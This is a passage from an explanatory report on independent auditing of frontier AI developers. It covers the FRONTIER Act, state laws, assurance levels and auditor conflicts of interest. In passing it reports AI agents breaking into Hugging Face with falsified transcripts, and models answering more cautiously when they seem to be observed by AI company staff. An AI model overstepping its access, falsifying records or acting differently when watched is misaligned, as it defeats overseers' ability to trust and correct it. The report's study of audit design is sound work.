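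Under the bill, the licensed verifier of a very large developer would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier could consider a violation rate, but it wouldn't be enough to decide the question. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to submit the metrics and methods they plan to use. They could propose randomly sampling a developer's logs, but the bill doesn't require this.

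| What the auditor needs | September accord | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | None | The developer's framework, or the verifier's approved methods |
| Complete log | Not mentioned | Access to records, but no explicit duty to log every session |
| Verdict on every case | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Random selection by the auditor | Not mentioned | Not required, but reports must describe their methods |
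| Freedom to publish | Auditors report to a board committee | The developer must publish each report within 30 days, with redactions |
| Penalty for false reports | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The lack of a logging duty is a serious gap because access to records is of little use if nobody made them. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without independent verification and records made as events happen.

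The penalty could deter some false reports. In the invented example, deterring a lie worth $10 million with 2,000 audits required a penalty of $8.4 million, which nine days of maximum fines would exceed. But if the lie were worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to be about $840 million, or more than two years of maximum fines. The government would also have to show that the developer knew its statement was false. The ban on false statements covers a fixed list of subjects, including the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, so it might not cover a misleading rate of everyday violations.

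Under the bill, developers would choose their own auditors and verifiers. Payment for the annual audit could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. A licence alone is weak protection, since Gujarat's unreliable pollution auditors were also certified. The bill would let the government order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, except that those were random and routine.

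A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

The House has not passed the bill. LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two committees on 23 July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

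The bill's two main sponsors may stop working together on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and that the Republican Jay Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

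### State and European rules

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported around the time of the accord that no law required third-party evaluation of AI models and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it. Some American states may be exceptions, because the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) includes recent state laws among the measures meant to formalise outside assessment.

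A bill published by the New York State Senate provides for an annual report by a third-party verifier, who would need state accreditation from 2029.

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. Trahan has since changed her position. An outline from 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

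A duty to audit can also achieve little if lawmakers define it too narrowly. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this, with deeper access at each level:

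| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
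| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough access to rule out deception that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff.

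The levels apply to a whole audit, but they also suggest how far to trust an estimated violation rate. An auditor who samples randomly from a log the developer supplied, and accepts that the log is complete, is roughly at AAL-1 on completeness. Checking the log against billing records would be a step towards AAL-2. Ruling out that the developer deleted sessions and falsified the matching bills would take something like AAL-4. The standard error could be the same in all three cases, so an audit report should state the level as well as the margin of error.

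### What outside assessors examined in 2026

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's model Astra before its public release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four business days.

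SecureBio tested for dangerous capabilities, so it did not measure how often Astra breaks rules in ordinary use. No test before release could have measured that from customers' sessions, because there were none yet. If SecureBio drew its questions at random from a larger set, its results also estimate how Astra would do on that set, but NPR doesn't report how SecureBio chose them.

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face started from a known incident. The share of transcripts it found to be falsified therefore can't be generalized to all of OpenAI's agents, regardless of how METR chose the transcripts.

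Experts disagree about whether auditors should sample ordinary use. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted on their own and that auditors need to observe a model without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

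Both have a point, because they are describing different tasks. A random sample of sessions can show how common violations are, but it will probably miss a dangerous ability that no user has yet tried to exploit. Transluce's own research supports Chiodo's concern about tests. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be, and the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but even a small change could matter when violations are rare.

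Short deadlines would also limit a random audit. If each session takes ten minutes to read, an auditor would need more than ten reviewers to read 2,000 sessions in four eight-hour days, compared with about two over 20 days. Estimating the invented developer's rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require reading 19,100 sessions, which would take about 100 reviewers four days.

### Disputes over payment and access

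Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have so little time because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models still give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

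Commercial auditors can have larger conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The FRONTIER Act's ban on auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer might or might not cover such a relationship, because the bill's definitions don't include that term.

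Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to keep developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American financial auditors.

Working inside a company gives auditors access to its staff. Chiodo thinks they need this above all, because a huge collection of documents is useless without someone to explain it. But Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects "cultural capture".

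Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Thieves or attackers could use model weights and details of safeguards, and competitors could exploit trade secrets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving embedded evaluators the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo considers any such right to redact a fatal concession, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

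The FRONTIER Act would let developers require annual auditors to review material on site and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Developers could also redact the published report for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction. Officials could see the full version of the verifiers' reports and challenge a redaction as too broad.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to checking a violation rate than to most other audit work. The auditor can read the sampled transcripts on site and take away only a few counts, such as missed violations and false flags. Because these counts reveal nothing about how the model works, protecting trade secrets would not justify a developer's refusal to let the auditor publish them.

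### Private auditors and government review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

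The case for government review is strongest for these capabilities, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified and a private auditor can't block a release. Miranda Bogen of CDT argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up.

Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want private auditors partly so that society doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and speed. Government review can also be less open. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. The public can't judge a review whose criteria are secret, even if the reviewers are well qualified.

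A review like the one in Gottheimer's bill would also leave published violation rates unchecked, because the NSA would examine a model's capabilities before release. The invented developer's error concerns what its system did in a million logged sessions.
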